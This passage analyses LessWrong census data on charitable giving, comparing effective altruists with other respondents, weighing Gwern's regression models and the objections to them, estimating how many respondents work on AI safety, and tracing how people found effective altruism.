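The published standard deviation of $116,676 implies that the largest gift was between about $1.27 million and $2.02 million. Let S be the total given, Q the sum of the squares of all the gifts, and M the largest gift. No gift is larger than M, so the square of each gift is at most M times that gift. Q is therefore at most M × S, and M is at least Q/S. The mean and standard deviation give a Q of about 4.08 trillion, and dividing this by the $3.2 million total gives the lower limit of $1.27 million. A gift of more than about $2.02 million would have produced a larger standard deviation than the one published.

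Without this person, the mean for 2023 would have been between $4,000 and $6,500. The apparent fall in average giving from 2023 to 2024 is therefore due to a single respondent, who may have been extremely generous, been joking, or added a few zeros by mistake.

Giving was less concentrated in 2024 but still very uneven. Seventeen of the 160 people who answered had each given more than $15,000, and the published brackets imply that these 17 gave at least 70% of the money.

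Few respondents have donated to LessWrong. In 2024, 18% of 246 respondents had ever given money to Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum, and only 13 described the amount as significant.

### Do effective altruists give more than other users?

In 2013, effective altruists reported giving almost five times as much on average as other respondents. Alexander found mean donations of $2,503 among 412 effective altruists and $523 among 853 others. The effective altruists were a third of the people who answered but gave about 70% of the money reported.

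Much of that money went to two organisations close to the forum, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, and CFAR, which runs the rationality workshops. Effective altruists gave the two an average of $800, almost a third of their donations, while other respondents gave $53. The two groups gave other existential risk charities an average of $16 and $2 respectively. These averages also depend on a few big donors. At least three quarters of all respondents had given nothing to MIRI or CFAR, and one person had given at least $57,000, about a sixth of the total respondents gave the two organisations.

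Alexander then divided each person's donations by their income. Effective altruists gave an average of 3.5% and everyone else gave 1%. Of the 947 people who reported both numbers, 55 gave at least 10%, and three gave half. He was reluctant to draw conclusions about the community because people who report both their income and their giving are an unusual group. One of his counts must be wrong, because he wrote that 602 of the 947 had given nothing, but also that only 450 people in the whole census had given nothing. The 602 may have included people whose donations were such a small share of their income that the figure was rounded down to zero.

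He also used blood donation to test whether effective altruists were more altruistic in general. Among people allowed to give blood, 51% of effective altruists had done so, compared with 47% of the others. The difference could be due to chance.

#### The accusation of hypocrisy

*Portrait of EAs I know*, a critical post by the blogger su3su2u1, describes people who spent several hundred hours in 2013 arguing about the most effective way to donate and then donated $200. The blogger admitted that the sample was "just a few", but also cited a LessWrong survey in which the median effective altruist had supposedly given nothing.

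A reader who ran a student group replied angrily that many of its members were in debt and skipping meals. Alexander made a similar point about himself. He was giving 10% of his salary as a junior doctor, about $5,000 a year, and hoped to give several times as much once he finished his training. Five years earlier he had been very excited about effective giving and had written a lot about it, but would have reported giving nothing on the survey.

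The pseudonymous researcher Gwern, who runs Gwern.net, tested both claims in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*. He combined the public data from the two censuses. To avoid counting anyone twice, he excluded 2014 respondents who said they had taken an earlier census, which left 2,253 people.

The accusation was false, at least for these two years. The median effective altruist had given $100, and the median for everyone else was $42.50. Gwern checked the difference with a rank test, putting all the donations in order of size to see whether one group tended to rank higher. A single enormous gift can't distort the result, because the test uses only its place in the order. The gap was far too large to be chance, though it was small in dollars, about $20 by the test's best estimate.

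#### Adjusting for age and income

Effective altruists might have given more simply because they were older or richer, so Gwern fitted several models that took both into account. The simplest has this form, where "ln" is the natural logarithm:

ln(1 + donation) = −2.06 + 1.27 × EA + 0.094 × age + 0.32 × ln(1 + income)

EA is 1 for people who call themselves effective altruists and 0 for everyone else. The model also included whether people went to the movement's events, which made no detectable difference. Gwern used logarithms because a few donations were thousands of times larger than the typical one and would otherwise have dominated the result. He added $1 to every donation because zero has no logarithm.

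For a 25-year-old earning $37,000, the model predicts a typical donation of about $38 for someone who isn't an effective altruist and $139 for someone who is. Predicted giving rises by about 10% with each extra year of age and by about 25% when income doubles, so the model predicts that richer people give a smaller share of what they earn.

The estimate that effective altruists give about three and a half times as much is very uncertain. It is based on 347 people, and the margin of error runs from 1.7 to 7.4 times as much. The software dropped anyone with a missing answer, and Alexander hadn't asked the second question in 2013, so the model left out everyone from that year. Gwern also fitted a more complicated model that could use incomplete answers from all 2,253 people. It also showed effective altruists giving more after adjusting for age and income.

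#### Objections to the analysis

In the discussion under *LW survey effective altruists and donations*, Gwern's readers argued at length about adding $1 to each donation. One pointed out that the model treats a rise from $1 to $9 as equal to a rise from $199 to $999, because both are fivefold increases after the dollar is added. Many respondents had given nothing, so the choice of $1 instead of, say, $100 could matter a great deal. Gwern doubted that it did and invited critics to use his data and code.

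One reader tried adding $100 instead of $1 in the model that used everyone's answers, and the effect of being an effective altruist fell from about 1.8 to 1.0. When he added $1,000, it fell to 0.5. The effect remained statistically significant each time.

The smaller coefficients don't mean smaller gifts, however, as converting them back into dollars shows:

| Amount added to each donation | Coefficient | Predicted gift from an effective altruist who would otherwise give $0 | Predicted gift from one who would otherwise give $50 |
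|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.8 | $5 | $308 |
| $100 | 1.0 | $172 | $308 |
| $1,000 | 0.5 | $649 | $731 |

In all the models, effective altruists give more, but the estimates of how much more vary greatly, especially for people who would otherwise give nothing. Comparing the groups directly avoids this problem. Another user charted donations separately for four age groups, and in each one the effective altruists were less likely to have given nothing and tended to have given larger amounts.

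The same readers disagreed about what would count as hypocrisy. Gwern cared about the total donated, since effective altruists themselves say that the amount of good done is what matters. A critic asked him whether a hundred effective altruists, one of whom gives $1 million while the rest give nothing, are really less hypocritical than a hundred people who each give $100. Gwern said yes, although he would prefer the money to come from more people so that it didn't depend on one donor's enthusiasm. The critic had the stronger argument, because the total measures how much money a movement raises and not whether its members live up to their beliefs.

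All the donation figures are self-reported, and effective altruists have more reason than others to exaggerate. But one user suspected that effective altruists' figures might be more accurate, because they seemed to cluster less around round numbers, as if the respondents had looked them up. If other respondents were guessing too high, the true gap between the two groups would be wider than reported.

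#### Does effective altruism make people give?

Some people may instead decide whether to call themselves effective altruists by whether they already give. One respondent in 2013 agreed with much of the philosophy and was undecided about claiming the label, then remembered not having given any money to charity that year and answered no. If many people decide this way, effective altruists will give more than others by definition, even if the movement has never persuaded anybody to donate.

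People's interest in giving may also come from their broader ethics. In another analysis of census answers, consequentialists gave 1.7 times as much as other respondents of the same age and income, about $40 compared with $23. Its author noted that adjusting for income could hide part of the effect, because some people choose a well-paid job to give more away. This limitation also applies to Gwern's models.

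Gwern worried most that the gap in giving might close with age, and his data contained very few older effective altruists. If a 20-year-old gives $60 instead of $20 but would have given $50,000 at age 50 anyway, the movement has achieved almost nothing by recruiting him.

Surveys of the wider effective altruism movement suggest that most members give modestly, even when they have jobs. Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, an analysis of its survey of effective altruists, reports that about a fifth of respondents gave at least 10% of their income in 2019. Among full-time workers who earned more than $10,000, the median was 2.9% of income. In the 2013 census, about 6% of those who reported both their income and their donations had given at least 10%, but that group included many students and people who weren't effective altruists.

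Nobody has repeated Gwern's analysis on the recent censuses, although their forms include all the necessary questions. Repeating it would be worthwhile because respondents are now several years older on average, and he thought the gap might disappear at older ages.

### How many work on AI safety?

One of Gwern's readers pointed out that, besides giving money, people can follow effective altruist ideas by working in advocacy, choosing a job that does good directly, or studying for a useful career.

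That career need not involve AI. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that actively involved effective altruists generally considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. In the comments, one of the people behind a larger survey called this overstated. In the larger survey, global poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare ranked well behind both. The most engaged members, though, favoured causes that affect the long-term future. A census respondent who answers yes to a question about effective altruism could therefore be focused on global poverty, animal welfare or AI risk.

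The census has never asked whether people work on AI safety. It has several questions that come near it:

| Respondents who | 2013 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work or study mainly in AI | 47 (2.9%) | 32 (18.0%) | 82 (15.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Do non-profit work | 46 (2.8%) | 22 (12.0%) | 36 (6.6%) | 27 (9.8%) |
| Belong to the AI alignment community ("yes") | – | – | – | 62 (23.8%) |
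| Have found a job or an employee through LessWrong | – | – | – | 34 (12.7%) |

The share of respondents working or studying in AI grew fivefold between 2013 and 2023. Their number also rose, from 47 to 82, while the census shrank by two thirds, so the share didn't grow just because people in other fields stopped answering. The AI industry grew enormously in those years, and some of these people may have entered the field because there were more jobs. Others may have moved into AI because of what they read on the forum, but their answers don't distinguish the two groups.

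The category covers all kinds of AI work, including that of an engineer who makes advertisements more persuasive or a student who has just begun a machine learning course. But it would miss some people who work on safety, because the form asks for one main field. A researcher who proves theorems about AI systems might choose mathematics, and someone who drafts regulations might choose law. Screwtape has also begun to doubt the boundary between AI and ordinary programming, the field that more than a third of respondents choose.

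Non-profit work is an even rougher guide. Many AI safety organisations are charities, but so are food banks and many hospitals. The biggest AI companies also employ safety researchers, who would presumably choose "for-profit work". The rise from 6.6% to 9.8% doesn't show a move into safety either. The number of people who chose non-profit work fell from 36 to 27, and chance alone would produce a difference in percentages at least that large about one time in eight.

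The closest measure of involvement in AI safety is the number of people who said they belonged to the alignment community, but at least 21 of those 62 people didn't choose AI as their field. Some of the 21 may do safety work in another field, and others may only read the research and go to social events.

Screwtape didn't include AI alignment in his list of communities in 2023, and he was surprised by how many people wrote it in. He also asked people to name the most important community in their lives. Forty named their family, 33 the rationalists, 16 effective altruism and five AI safety. He found it odd that a field of work could be someone's most important community. He had once been a programmer and had never thought of software engineers the way he thought of his old church or the people he played Dungeons & Dragons with.

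The public file should let an analyst count the people who both work in AI and say they belong to the alignment community. That count would still include a few enthusiasts with unrelated AI jobs, but it would estimate the number of safety workers much better than any single row of the table.

#### Jobs found through the forum

In 2024, 22 people said they had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community once, and 12 had done so repeatedly. Another 17 weren't sure, or thought the community had been one of several factors. For comparison, 24 people had been in a relationship with someone they met through it.

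Thirteen per cent is high for a website where most people come to read essays. It probably overstates the share among all users, since the census attracts people who write posts and go to meetups, who are the most likely to hear of a job. The question also combines employers with employees and covers every kind of work, so someone who hired a web designer from a local meetup would answer yes. The forum does work as a professional network for some of its active members, but the answers can't show how often it leads to work in AI safety.

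#### The most important problem in the field

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask his colleagues what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Screwtape put both questions on the 2024 census. Many of the problems people named concerned AI alignment, and around 45% of the answers to the second question were "I am", far more than Screwtape had expected.

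The 45% is not the share of respondents who work on alignment, because each person chose both the field and the problem. A chemist working on better batteries, for example, could truthfully answer "I am". People who had no good answer could also leave the box empty. An analyst could still count by hand the people who named alignment as the problem and wrote "I am", which comes close to saying that they work on AI safety.

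### What do they think of LessWrong's turn to AI?

Most respondents approve of it, without much enthusiasm. The median rating in the 2023 census was 7 out of 10. About 40% gave it an 8 or more, and 20% gave it a 4 or less.

Respondents were more positive about LessWrong as a whole. In the same census, 84% of 473 people thought the site's net effect on the world had been good, 14% thought it neutral and 12 people chose "actively evil".

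In the question about AI content, respondents were asked what was good for the world, not what they enjoyed reading. When Screwtape asked for the best and worst things about LessWrong, AI content was a common answer to both. In 2024, people again complained that there was too much of it. Screwtape ignores most of the AI posts and assumes that somebody else reads only those, so two regular users may have very different ideas of what LessWrong is.

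The approval rating may overstate approval among everyone who has used the site. The people who disliked the change most had three years to leave, and the census can't reach those who did.

### How many people came to these causes through LessWrong?

As with neoreactionaries, the census can't show what share of effective altruists came from the forum. That would require a survey of effective altruists.

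An early survey of the movement did so in about 2014. When it asked where people had heard of effective altruism, LessWrong was by far the most common answer:

| Where people heard of effective altruism | People |
|---|---|
| LessWrong | 255 |
| A friend | 119 |
| Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | 41 |
| GiveWell, which recommends charities | 39 |

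The 255 people who had come through LessWrong were 31% of those who answered. That figure would be too high if forum users were especially likely to see the survey or fill it in, but this matters less than usual because the movement was so small. The organisers cited an estimate of one to two thousand effective altruists worldwide. If that was right, these 255 people made up about an eighth to a quarter of the movement, and anyone who had come through LessWrong but missed the survey would raise that share.

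In 2023 and 2024, only 4% to 5% of census respondents had found LessWrong through an effective altruism site. Effective altruism has grown much larger since 2014 and has many more ways of attracting people, so LessWrong probably accounts for a smaller share of its newcomers today.

Finding out how many people came to AI safety through LessWrong would take a separate survey of the field, because the census would include only a small part of it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 people worked on AI safety in 2024 and 300 of them had come to it through LessWrong. If one in ten of those 300 took the census, they would be 30 of its 279 respondents. If 900 had come through LessWrong but only one in thirty took the census, there would again be 30. The census results would be the same whether 30% of the field had come through LessWrong or 90%.

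A survey of safety researchers can avoid this problem only if its organisers find people through their employers or publications, because recruiting through LessWrong would bring in too many people who entered the field that way. The wording of the question also matters. A researcher who first heard of AI risk from a friend, took it seriously after reading the Sequences and found a job through a university could truthfully give any of the three as their route into the field.
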